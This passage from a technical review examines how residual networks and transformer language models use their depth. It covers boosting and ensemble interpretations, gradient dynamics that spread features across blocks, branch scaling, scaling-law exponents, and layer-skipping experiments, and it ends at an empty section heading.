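Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017) avoid the problem of nonlinearity by dividing the output among blocks instead of paths. In *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, they compare a residual network to boosting, in which each new member of an ensemble corrects the earlier ones. They attach a temporary linear classifier after every block and count the change in weighted score across each block as that block's contribution. These changes add up to the final score because the intermediate scores cancel.

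In the two-block example, the running sum goes from 0.8 to 1.3 to 1.6. The first block contributes 0.5 and the second contributes 0.3, which add to the initial 0.8 to give exactly 1.6. But the second contribution depends on the first block's output, so the members of this ensemble are not separate models. The cancellation also isn't evidence about residual networks in particular, since attaching classifiers to a plain network would give the same identity.

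The stronger result concerns a training method that builds the network block by block. Let cₜ measure how well the temporary classifier's scores agree with the correct labels before block t, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method gives more weight to training examples that the network still gets wrong. Suppose each block satisfies

(cₜ₊₁² − cₜ²) / (1 − cₜ²) ≥ γ²,

which means that it closes at least a fraction γ² of the remaining gap. Under this and a further technical condition, the training error with T blocks is at most exp(−Tγ²/2). With γ² = 0.04, the bound is 37% for 50 blocks and 1.8% for 200.

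This guarantee does not apply to ordinary training, which adjusts all blocks together. On CIFAR-10, a 25-block network trained block by block reached 82.1% accuracy, and training all its blocks together afterward raised this to 88.1%. A network trained jointly from the start, with the same total number of updates, reached 90.0%. On photographs of house numbers, both procedures reached 96.8%. Much of the training can therefore be done one block at a time, though on CIFAR-10 the network was more accurate when its blocks could adapt to one another throughout.

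Chen and colleagues try to recover the individual paths with jets, which are truncated Taylor series treated as functions. To split F₂(a + b), they expand F₂ once around a and once around b, take a weighted average, and keep whatever is left as a remainder. Adding more terms to the series does not generally make the remainder vanish. In the two-block example, F₂ is flat around both 0.8 and 0.5, so the remainder is the entire 0.3. Chen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to rewrite a network, and leave the size of the remainder to be determined by experiment.

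In several GPT-type language models, the expansions produced outputs whose cosine similarity to the original outputs was close to 1. This test split only the last step, which turns the final residual stream into next-token scores. One version used each block's actual output, which includes the effects of all earlier blocks, so its success is evidence that the model can be divided into blocks, but not that it can be divided into 2ⁿ paths.

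Chen and colleagues also isolated paths through single MLPs to see which word endings each one promoted. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, MLPs 6 and 18 both promoted "-ing". The researchers suggest that several MLPs may work together on such a function, but each could also perform it separately.

### Why jointly trained paths are not an ordinary ensemble

Even if the output were an exact sum of paths, the paths would not form an ensemble in the usual statistical sense. Averaging helps an ordinary ensemble because its members make partly different errors. For squared error and equal weights, the relationship is exact:

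error of the average = average error of the members − variance of the members' predictions.

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The variance of the predictions around their mean of 10.5 is 6.25, and the squared error of their average is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25.

Ensemble members trained separately must each predict the answer alone, while joint training scores only their combined prediction. If the two models predicted 108 and −87, their average would still be 10.5 and the joint loss would not change, even though neither model would be useful alone. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found that jointly trained members do develop offsetting biases like these, and that the resulting diversity does not carry over to new data. On ImageNet, five separately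 trained ResNet18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy together, compared with 62.7% for five trained jointly.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) had reported a similar gap on CIFAR-100. Single ResNet34 networks had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, and averaging ten of them raised it to 76.9%. Training the sum of ten such networks as one model gave only 68.9%, worse than a single network. With wider networks, the jointly trained sum did slightly better than a single network but still worse than the separately trained ensemble.

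A residual network is also trained on its combined output, so its individual paths need not give sensible predictions alone. Averaging them may therefore not bring the same benefit as averaging separately trained networks. The comparison is imperfect because the paths in a residual network share nearly all their weights, unlike the networks in these experiments, which shared none.

The paths share weights, which limits how different their errors can be. Two random paths of length 27 in a 54-block network have 13.5 branches in common on average, and an error in one branch affects half of all paths. The network has 18 quadrillion paths but only 54 sets of branch weights. If averaging reduces the network's errors, the reduction depends on how many blocks compute similar things with different errors, which is at most 54.

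## Why gradient descent might spread one feature over several blocks

Each block in a residual network has its own weights and could specialise completely, so any tendency for blocks to compute similar things has to come from training. Gradient descent adjusts a block according to its input and how a change in its output would affect the loss. In a deep residual network, both can be nearly the same for neighbouring blocks.

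### The error signal at each block

Let xₖ be the running sum after block k, and let gₖ be the gradient of the loss with respect to xₖ, which acts as the block's error signal. The block as a whole has the Jacobian I + Jₖ, where Jₖ is the branch's, so the chain rule gives

gₖ₋₁ = (I + Jₖ)ᵀ gₖ = gₖ + Jₖᵀ gₖ,

where ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Working backwards from the last of n blocks gives

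gₖ = (I + Jₖ₊₁)ᵀ (I + Jₖ₊₂)ᵀ … (I + Jₙ)ᵀ gₙ.

Every block receives the final gradient gₙ multiplied by one factor for each later block. The products for blocks 20 and 21 differ by a single factor, (I + J₂₁)ᵀ. If each Jacobian shrinks every vector to at most 2% of its length, the error signals at neighbouring blocks differ by at most 2%, and the signals at blocks ten apart differ by at most 22%. The inputs to neighbouring blocks are close if each branch's output is small relative to the running sum, which is a separate condition.

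To see what the blocks then learn, take a branch with one weight matrix, F(x) = Wφ(x), where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. For a single training example, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by −η gₖ φ(xₖ₋₁)ᵀ. On the same input, the branch's output changes by

−η ‖φ(xₖ₋₁)‖² gₖ.

Each block therefore moves the running sum against its error signal, the first-order effect that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured. Two neighbouring blocks with nearly the same input and error signal add nearly the same correction. In a plain network, neighbouring layers don't have such similar inputs because each layer replaces the vector it receives. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* shows the same difference, since its theory has to account for correlations between layers only in residual networks.

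In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) regard such similar corrections as a waste of capacity. They trained networks of this type on CIFAR-10 and found that adding layers beyond 8 did not improve them. The networks also did much worse than ones that applied the ReLU after the weight matrix, an order that makes the error signals of neighbouring blocks less alike.

### How four blocks share a target

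The following examples use one or a few weights per block and leave out most of what happens in a real network. Suppose four blocks together must add 0.8 to the running sum when some feature is present. Block k contributes aₖ, and the loss is ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ − 0.8)².

In the simplest case, each aₖ is a trainable weight. All four weights have the same gradient, so if they start at zero, they stay equal and each reaches 0.2. The loss would be just as low if one block contributed the whole 0.8.

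Blocks in sequence also act on one another's results. Suppose each multiplies the running sum by 1 + w, and the network must turn 1 into 1.8. From a zero start the weights again stay equal, and training ends when

(1 + w)⁴ = 1.8,

which gives w ≈ 0.158. The four branches contribute 0.633 directly, and the other 0.167 comes from paths through two or more branches. The blocks still share the work equally, but each needs to learn less than 0.2 because later blocks amplify what earlier ones add.

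Real branches usually have at least two layers, so their contributions are products of weights. The simplest example is the square aₖ = uₖ². If r is the amount still missing from the target, a gradient step multiplies every uₖ by the same factor, 1 + 2ηr, so the ratios between contributions never change, and a block that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. This is true for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, and in this example it is also true for larger steps. If one contribution starts at 0.01 and the other three at 0.001, the first ends at 0.615 and the others at 0.062 each.

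Weight decay might be expected to even out such differences. Suppose a contribution is the product of two separate weights, a = uv, and the penalty is half the sum of their squares. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

½(u² + v²) ≥ |uv| = |a|.

The smallest weight-decay penalty for a contribution of size a is therefore |a|. One block that contributes 0.8 has the same penalty as four that contribute 0.2 each, and any other division of 0.8 has the same penalty as long as all contributions have the same sign. Contributions of 1.0 and −0.2 also sum to 0.8, but their penalty is 1.2, so weight decay discourages blocks from cancelling one another.

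This indifference occurs only with products of two weights. The table adds examples with one and three weights, where the weights within each contribution start equal.

| Weights multiplied in each contribution | Contributions after a 10:1:1:1 start | Penalty, one block contributes 0.8 | Penalty, each block contributes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.207 and three of 0.198 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Two | 0.615 and three of 0.062 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
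| Three | 0.789 and three of 0.004 | 1.29 | 2.05 |

When each block's contribution to a feature is a single weight, both gradient descent and weight decay favour an even split across blocks. When each contribution is the product of three weights, a block that starts ahead grows proportionally faster, and weight decay also favours concentration. So even if gradient descent doesn't favour any particular layer for a feature, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the feature can spread over several blocks but won't necessarily do so. How evenly the blocks share it depends on their starting weights and on how many weights are multiplied together in each contribution.

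In all these examples, each block adds a smaller version of the same complete feature, so the layers don't compute any feature jointly.

### Depth as extra hidden width

A real branch contains M neurons, where M is its hidden width. In Chizat's theory of very deep networks, neurons in neighbouring blocks act much like neurons in the same block. The error bound given earlier is 1/n + 1/√(nM) for a network of n blocks. The second term, the sampling error, depends only on the total number of neurons, nM, which Chizat calls the effective width. It is therefore the same for 10 blocks of 80 neurons as for 80 blocks of 10. The first term, the error from taking finite steps, is smaller for the deeper network.

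Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. The number of neurons in a block corresponds to the batch size, and 1/n corresponds to the learning rate. Training with many small batches and a low learning rate can follow nearly the same course as training with fewer large batches, because the random errors average out over the steps.

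Blocks that are far apart can learn different things. In one experiment, Chizat gave one neuron in every block the same starting weights and initialized all other neurons independently. After training, the weights of these neurons varied gradually from the first block to the last. A proof bounds how quickly weights can change with depth in the infinitely deep model, but the bound grows exponentially with training time. The theory therefore supports the idea that neighbouring blocks are interchangeable, but the support weakens after long training.

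Whether neighbouring blocks compute a feature jointly or each compute it in full depends on how many neurons they devote to it. Consider abs(x) again, which needs one neuron for ReLU(x) and another for ReLU(−x). With one neuron per block, no block can compute it alone, so at least two must do so jointly. In a wider block, suppose k neurons respond to x and each is equally likely to be of either kind. The chance that one kind is missing is

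2¹⁻ᵏ,

which is 50% for two neurons, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Depth can therefore act as extra width without producing any features that cross layers, if each block has enough neurons for a complete copy.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the theory to networks in which the number of dimensions in the running sum, D, also grows. The error in the activations is then at most of order

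1/n + √(D/(nM)) + 1/√D.

For 48 blocks with M = 4D, the middle term is about 0.07, ignoring constants. In the Llama 3 models, M is three to four times D, and the ratio D/(nM) falls as the models get larger. By this measure, the larger Llama 3 models are closer to the conditions the theory requires.

The unknown constants matter, however. Chaintron and colleagues state that theirs grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps. Their proof also omits the layer normalisation that transformers use. For both reasons, it cannot show that a language model is close to the limit after a full training run.

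A more direct test is to replace successive blocks with parallel ones. In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, in which neighbouring layers were grouped. Within a group, all the attention branches read the same residual stream and add their outputs together, and then all the MLPs do the same. They also split each original layer into two successive ones. All versions had 124 million parameters and were trained once on about 10 billion tokens.

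| Successive stages | Original layers per stage | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.615 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.236 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.135 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.076 |
| 24 | half | 3.063 |

Four stages of three parallel layers achieved 89% of the improvement from one stage to twelve. Parallel attention branches cannot refine or build on one another's results, and neither can parallel MLPs, so most of the improvement does not require such dependence within groups of three layers. The loss with four stages was still higher than in the original network, and it was much higher when all 12 layers were parallel. The experiment shows what a network can learn when its layers are parallel, which may differ from what ordinary training produces. The benefit of depth also depends on the task. Zhou and Bordelon trained networks of several shapes on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, with one run per shape,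 and a single wide block had the lowest training loss.

### How branch scaling changes what a block can learn

Whether branches are scaled by 1/√n or 1/n also affects how alike the blocks are and what each can learn. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) made an early theoretical case for 1/√n, using methods from physics to argue that hidden layers keep learning features even at infinite depth.

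With 1/√n scaling in a network of n blocks, each block's output has a random part from its starting weights and a part that it learns. Yang and colleagues calculate that the random part is about 1/√n in size and the learned part about 1/n. In a network of 100 blocks, these are 0.1 and 0.01. The random parts are independent, so they partly cancel and add up to about √100 × 0.1 = 1. The learned parts are highly correlated, so they add up to about 100 × 0.01 = 1. The learned parts therefore contribute about as much in total as the random parts, even though they are ten times smaller in each block.

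Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, proved convergence to a limit of this kind for blocks with one weight matrix. The backward pass reuses the weights of the forward pass, which complicates the analysis by creating correlations between activations and gradients. They found that these correlations add only about 1/n² per block during training, so their total over all blocks vanishes as depth increases.

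A shared correction can be hard to detect from the blocks' outputs. If the random parts are at right angles and the learned parts are identical, the cosine between two blocks' outputs is

(1/n²) / (1/n + 1/n²) = 1/(n + 1),

or about 0.01 for 100 blocks. A low cosine is therefore compatible with blocks that have all learned the same thing.

This explanation does not work well for GPT-2. Zhou and Bordelon measured an average cosine of 0.18 between the updates of neighbouring layers after 15,000 training steps. By then the total squared size of the updates was about 97 times its value before training, so the original random outputs made up little of what the layers added. Neighbouring layers had learned to add mostly different things for a given token, although this may be because their starting weights differed. Liu and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between neighbouring updates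 in trained language models.

The scaling also determines whether a block can learn nonlinearly. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, illustrate this with a branch that has two weights and multiplies its input h by w₂w₁. Training changes the weights by Δw₁ and Δw₂, so the branch's output before scaling changes by

h(w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂).

The first two terms give the effect of changing one weight while the other keeps its starting value, and the last appears only when both change. For the whole network to change by a moderate amount, each block should contribute about 1/n. With 1/√n scaling, the weight changes must then be about 1/√n, so the last term contributes only about 1/n¹·⁵ after scaling. With 100 blocks, that is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for each of the other terms. With 1/n scaling, the weight changes don't have to shrink with depth, and all three terms contribute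 about 0.01.

In an MLP, the first weight matrix determines what each neuron detects, and the second determines what it adds to the residual stream. If the last term is negligible, the block can adjust either one, but it gains almost nothing extra from combining the two changes. Dey and colleagues call such a block lazy because it stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights. The network as a whole can still learn features. Yang and colleagues show that in the infinitely deep limit, learned changes in different blocks still multiply one another, while those within a block only add. A feature that depends on two learned changes working together would then need at least two blocks.

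Yang and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two layers per block. With two blocks, when they doubled the learning rate, they had to divide the branch scale by four to keep performance similar, as expected if the changes to a block's two matrices multiply. With 1,024 blocks, they only had to halve the branch scale, as expected if the changes add.

Dey and colleagues argue for CompleteP, a method that combines 1/n scaling with matching adjustments to the training settings. In their transformers, only this method kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. Compared with a common method that does not adjust for depth, it saved 11.8% of the training computation in a 32-layer model and 34.4% in a 179-layer one, both with about 1.5 billion parameters excluding embeddings. Scaling by 1/√n did worse than the common method at both depths. These results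 are consistent with an advantage from nonlinear learning within blocks, but the comparison changes several aspects of training at once.

Yang and colleagues say the disadvantage of 1/n scaling is that neighbouring blocks become redundant. Over a fraction ε of the network's depth, the activations change by about ε with 1/n scaling and about √ε with 1/√n scaling, so over 1% of the depth they change by about 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. 1/n scaling therefore lets each block learn its own nonlinear features but also gives neighbouring blocks more similar inputs. Zhou and Bordelon tried to avoid this trade-off by widening the running sum in proportion to the total number of neurons. On the Shakespeare text, their network of about 815 million parameters had a training loss of 0.368, compared with 0.392 with the usual proportions. A model that large could memorise much of such a small dataset, so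 this is weak evidence about language models in general.

Under either scaling, each block is meant to contribute about 1/n of the total learned change, averaged over all dimensions of the stream. This does not require every feature to be spread over all blocks. In the 32-layer model of Dey and colleagues, which has 64 residual blocks and 1,984 dimensions, one block's share is about 1/64, or 0.016. A change of size 1 along a single direction has a root-mean-square size of 1/√1,984, or about 0.022, across all dimensions. Constants aside, a single block could therefore write almost a whole feature without exceeding its share.

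### What makes the blocks unequal

Random starting weights are the first source of differences, as in the example with squares. A neuron that already responds slightly to a useful pattern has a head start, and chance determines which block contains that neuron. Starting weights also affect whether neurons within a block stay different. Chizat shows that if the output weights start much smaller than a critical size, two neurons with the same input weights will represent the same feature throughout training. At the critical size, they usually develop differently.

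Thresholds increase these differences. If a branch applies its ReLU after the weight matrix, the error signal reaches the matrix only through active neurons. Suppose two blocks receive identical error signals and each neuron is active half the time, independently in each block. The cosine between the signals that reach their matrices is then about ½ instead of 1. With the absolute value function in place of ReLU, half the entries change sign and the expected cosine is zero. Blocks can therefore receive almost the same gradient from the running sum and still learn different features. Yang and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value function greatly improved training in deep networks with one layer per block.

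Normalisation and the growth of the residual stream make early blocks less interchangeable than late ones. In De and Smith's analysis of networks before training, each branch adds an output of about the same size to the stream. If these outputs are at right angles to the stream, the first block turns it by 45 degrees, the fourth by 27 degrees and the fiftieth by 8 degrees. Normalisation removes differences in length, so the angle determines how much the next block's input changes.

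In GPT-2, the embedding is so small that the first layer can change the direction of the stream even more. Zhou and Bordelon found that before training, the average layer's contribution had about eight times the squared length of the embedding's. Training then increased the combined squared contribution of all layers from about 0.08 to 9.7 per dimension. As the stream grows, a later layer must add a larger vector to have the same effect on the next layer's normalised input.

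The strongest constraint comes from features that need other features as inputs. Suppose block 9 detects cars from wheels and windows. Blocks 1 to 8 can supply the wheel feature, but block 9 cannot use anything that a later block adds. The gradient reflects this in the equation

g₈ = g₉ + J₉ᵀ g₉.

The second term includes the benefit of giving the car detector a better input. Only blocks 1 to 8 receive that benefit, so the wheel feature must be computed by block 8 to help the car detector. It also can't be computed until its own inputs are in the stream.

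Gradient descent can therefore spread a feature only over the blocks between these two points. If 12 blocks have to compute a chain of four features, each dependent on the one before, each feature gets three blocks on average. A chain of 12 features would leave one block for each, so none could spread. Chains can also be uneven, so within the same network some features may have many possible blocks and others very few.

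## Which view fits the layers of language models

Each layer performs a different function if the features in a transformer form long chains, but many layers can perform the same function if the chains are short. Liu and colleagues tested three competing accounts of depth in trained language models and concluded that most layers average out one another's errors. Several other studies also found that language models build features in fewer successive steps than their depth would allow. However, layers in some of the same models depend heavily on earlier layers, which simple averaging does not explain.

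### What each view predicts

The three accounts are compositional use of depth, smooth refinement as in a neural ODE, and ensemble averaging, in which each layer produces its own noisy estimate of the whole change the network needs.

| Measurement | Composition | Smooth refinement | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple inputs | stop changing early | change at every layer | change at every layer |
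| Effect of more layers | new layers add new features | every step gets smaller | every step gets smaller |
| Neighbouring updates | no clear prediction | point in similar directions | are mostly unrelated |
| Depth-limited part of the loss | depends on the data | falls as 1/depth³ | falls as 1/depth |

If the composition account is right, the first 12 layers of a 24-layer model should resemble the layers of a 12-layer model, since both models have to compute the same low-level features first. Under the other two accounts, the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, each making a smaller change.

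### How far each layer turns the residual stream

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model. For each token, they measured the angle between the residual stream before and after every layer. The first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. The layers between them turned it by much smaller angles, which were similar to one another.

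The tokens fell into two clusters. The larger cluster, with 99.6% of tokens, resembled an idealised pattern in which every middle layer turns the stream by 26 degrees. The other 0.4% resembled a pattern in which the turning stops after a few layers. The tokens the researchers checked in this smaller cluster were the first in their documents, so the model had no earlier text to use. Early stopping therefore seems to reflect a token's position more than its simplicity.

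In deeper Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/depth, while the first and last layers still made large turns. Two other model families, Qwen 2.5 and OPT, gave broadly similar results, although in OPT the last few layers, not just the final one, differed from the middle layers.

These results are evidence against a strict hierarchy in which easy tokens finish early. They are weaker evidence against composition in general, because the angle measures how far a layer turns the stream, not what the layer adds. A layer that builds a new feature and a layer that repeats its neighbour's work could both turn the stream by 26 degrees.

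Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighbouring updates to distinguish smooth refinement from averaging, and found only weak correlations. Like 1/√n scaling, weak correlations can be consistent with a large shared contribution. If 100 layers each add an update of length 0.01, their sum has a length of 0.1 when the updates are at right angles, but 0.33 when every pair has a cosine of 0.1. We would also expect weak correlations if the layers do different things.

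### Why averaging gives a loss proportional to 1/depth

Suppose n layers together have to add a quantity t to the stream. Each layer adds (t + eᵢ)/n, where eᵢ is that layer's error, with mean zero and variance σ². The total is

t + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

If the errors are independent, averaging them leaves a variance of σ²/n. Near the best possible output, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the additional loss is proportional to σ²/n. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves the additional loss.

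Smooth refinement gives a different exponent. Each of n steps covers 1/n of the path and misses the curve by about 1/n². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √n × 1/n² = 1/n¹·⁵, and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/n³. If they all point in the same direction, the total error is 1/n and the loss is proportional to 1/n².

Real layers are likely to share some of their errors, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for the squared error of an average of n predictors:

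loss = C + (A − C)/n.

A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. With A = 5 and C = 1, the loss is 2 for 4 layers and 1.25 for 16, and it never falls below 1.

Peng and colleagues applied the formula to small attention-only models that had to find the two items in a list most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary attention, the loss above its floor fell approximately as 1/depth for every data distribution they tried. With linear attention, which cannot focus sharply on a few items, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. In the main version of the model, all layers look up labels in the same unchanging list, so they form an ensemble by design. A version in which each layer works on the previous layer's output showed a similar trend. Peng and colleagues caution that full language models may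 not work this way.

### Networks trained to imitate a deeper network

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted exponents by training "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a deeper "teacher" network. The teacher had 128 residual blocks with random weights, and the students had between 6 and 48. None of the networks had attention, and all had a residual stream of 32 dimensions, so no student lost accuracy by being narrower than its teacher.

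When all the teacher's blocks shared one set of weights, its activations followed a smooth path. The exponent for the students' loss was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3, as the theory of smooth refinement predicts. With independent weights in each block, the teacher's path was jagged, a student with fewer blocks could not follow it step by step, and the exponent was close to 1. These students also resembled Pythia in that their updates were even, shrank as 1/depth, and were weakly correlated with neighbouring updates.

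As a further check, the researchers gave each student block two MLPs arranged like a more accurate method for solving differential equations. This raised the exponent to about 4 with a smooth teacher, though theory predicted 5, but the exponent stayed near 1 with an independent teacher, which has no smooth path for the method to approximate.

One weakness of the experiment as a guide to language models is that smooth refinement can also produce an exponent near 1 if training is incomplete. This happened when the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, because students then learned too slowly to converge. Language models also learn peaked distributions, since often only a few next tokens are plausible. Liu and colleagues respond that they are interested in the loss that remains after convergence. But Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, estimate that unfinished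 training accounts for half of the reducible loss in a model that makes the best use of its available compute.

The other weakness is that no teacher had a hierarchy of features, so the experiment does not show the exponent that composition would produce. The angles between neighbouring updates are also less informative than they first appear, because they were smaller in students with a smooth teacher but still far from zero.

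### The depth term in the loss of real models

For real language models, Liu and colleagues used results from Chinchilla, a DeepMind study that trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the loss to

loss = a/mᵖ + b/ℓᵠ + c/Dʳ + L₀,

where m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. After excluding the 40 results with the highest losses, they had 203 left. The depth exponent q was 1.2 ± 0.3, the width exponent p was 0.98 ± 0.08, and the data exponent r was 0.30 ± 0.01. The formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average, and were about as accurate on results held out from the fit.

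Because the first and last layers behave differently, the researchers also replaced ℓ with ℓ − 2. The depth exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the predicted value of 1. Both results are far from the exponent of 3 for fully trained smooth refinement.

When the researchers resampled the data 200 times, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is a fifteenth of the error in the original fit, so the two estimates of uncertainty can hardly both be right. Width and depth are hard to separate because wider Chinchilla models tend to be deeper, with depth growing roughly as m⁰·⁶⁷. If all the models had followed this trend exactly, the fit could not have distinguished a term in 1/ℓ from one in 1/m⁰·⁶⁷.

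Liu and Gore go further and propose that the depth exponent is 1 for current language models, whatever the details of their data or architecture. Their formula with this exponent fits the Chinchilla results well. They call the evidence from Pythia less conclusive because its models cover a narrow range of sizes. The Farseer models can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth, because their widths and depths are exactly proportional.

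If the formula is correct, limited depth accounts for the smallest part of the reducible loss. Liu and Gore calculate that unfinished training, limited width and limited depth contribute in the ratio 3:2:1 when model shape and training data are best balanced. Doubling only the number of layers would then halve the part due to limited depth, which is one sixth of the reducible loss, and so reduce the reducible loss by about 8%.

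### Skipping layers

Scaling exponents are indirect evidence about what layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested individual layers directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed maths problems and measured how much the updates from later layers changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later updates, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction but depend little on one another.

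The researchers then skipped each layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. They also applied the logit lens, which feeds the residual stream from an intermediate layer into the model's output step to see which tokens the model would predict at that point. These predictions began to converge on the final ones around the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token and does not compute intermediate results for later use.

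Weak dependence between late layers has been described as refinement, but it fits averaging better, because a layer that refines an estimate depends on the estimate it receives from earlier layers. It also fits a third possibility, in which each late layer adds a different piece of evidence about the next token. Part of the weak dependence may come from the growth of the residual stream, which makes each late update a small part of the next layer's input.

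The direction of the updates also changed in the middle of the model. In much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests that layers were erasing information. In the second half, they pointed partly along it, as they would if layers were amplifying features already present. Csordás and colleagues note that superposition makes this interpretation uncertain, since the stream mixes many overlapping features.

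The division varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly used one another's results from previous tokens. Around layer 40, the model began to combine information across tokens, and one layer drew on most of the earlier layers.

The pattern also appears in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) applied similar tests to 26 of these models from seven families. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation, and the contrast with earlier layers grew as models got larger. ESM3, which learns from both the sequences and the shapes of proteins, was an exception. Its first 60% of layers added little to its ability to predict the effects of mutations, and most of the improvement came in the remaining layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early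 layers bring the two kinds of data into a common form. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its weights for each token, the contrast did not grow with size.

### Do harder inputs use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by composing intermediate results, a problem with more steps should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with maths problems of increasing difficulty and questions that link several facts. They calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers that affect later tokens, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of linked facts. But they used only 20 examples at each level, and a harder problem may require more written steps without making any single token harder to predict.

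Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They define "effective depth" as the layer at which a model switches from building features to adjusting its prediction. The term is unrelated to the effective paths of Veit and colleagues. They located this layer in three ways, and the table gives its position as a share of total depth for the instruction-tuned models on school maths problems.

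| Parameters | Layers | Updates start to point along the stream | Difference from final prediction falls by half | Top five tokens start to match final ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the first measure, the larger models use about the same share of their layers for each phase. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase on competition problems, or in versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. But the choice of measure matters a lot. The 32-billion-parameter model has 18 layers after the switch by the first measure and only six by the second. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second measure put the switch at layer 1 on school maths problems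 and at layers 20 and 24 on the other two datasets.

Some tokens become a model's top prediction at earlier layers than others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) measured this using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first token took the most layers to become the top prediction.

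Some of this difference could arise without the model adapting its use of depth. More than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. A layer that nearly always predicts a common word will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. The result is also compatible with the even update angles in Pythia-410m, because the residual stream can keep turning after the top prediction stops changing.

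Gupta and colleagues found more direct evidence of separate stages by copying activations between tasks. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from a task of labelling text as positive or negative. When they replaced activations at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they did so after a transition in the middle layers, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. Early layers that followed the replacement could still identify the kind of answer the question required, but later layers did not.

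Training affects how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and found, by inspecting individual examples, that deeper calculations used more layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on arithmetic changed little. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) likewise found, for relational reasoning, the strongest signs of adaptive depth in models trained with fewer constraints. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports higher depth scores for models that gain layers during training and for models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Skip connections therefore do not make the weak use of late layers inevitable.

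### Matching the layers of a shallow model to a deep one

The composition view differs from the other two on what a deeper model does with its additional layers. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's.

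The best matches between the two models followed relative depth, as expected if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. In that case, layer 14 of the smaller model, its halfway point, should match layer 24 of the larger. If the larger model instead computed the same features first and then added new ones, its layer 14 should match layer 14 of the smaller model, and its last 20 layers should be hard to predict from the smaller model.

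This is the most direct evidence against the idea that additional layers mainly build higher-level features. It comes from only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The larger model is also much wider, and a linear map from the smaller model could miss features that only the larger one has. The result is consistent with either refinement or averaging, and also with composition that happens at the same relative depths in both models.

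### How much layers depend on one another

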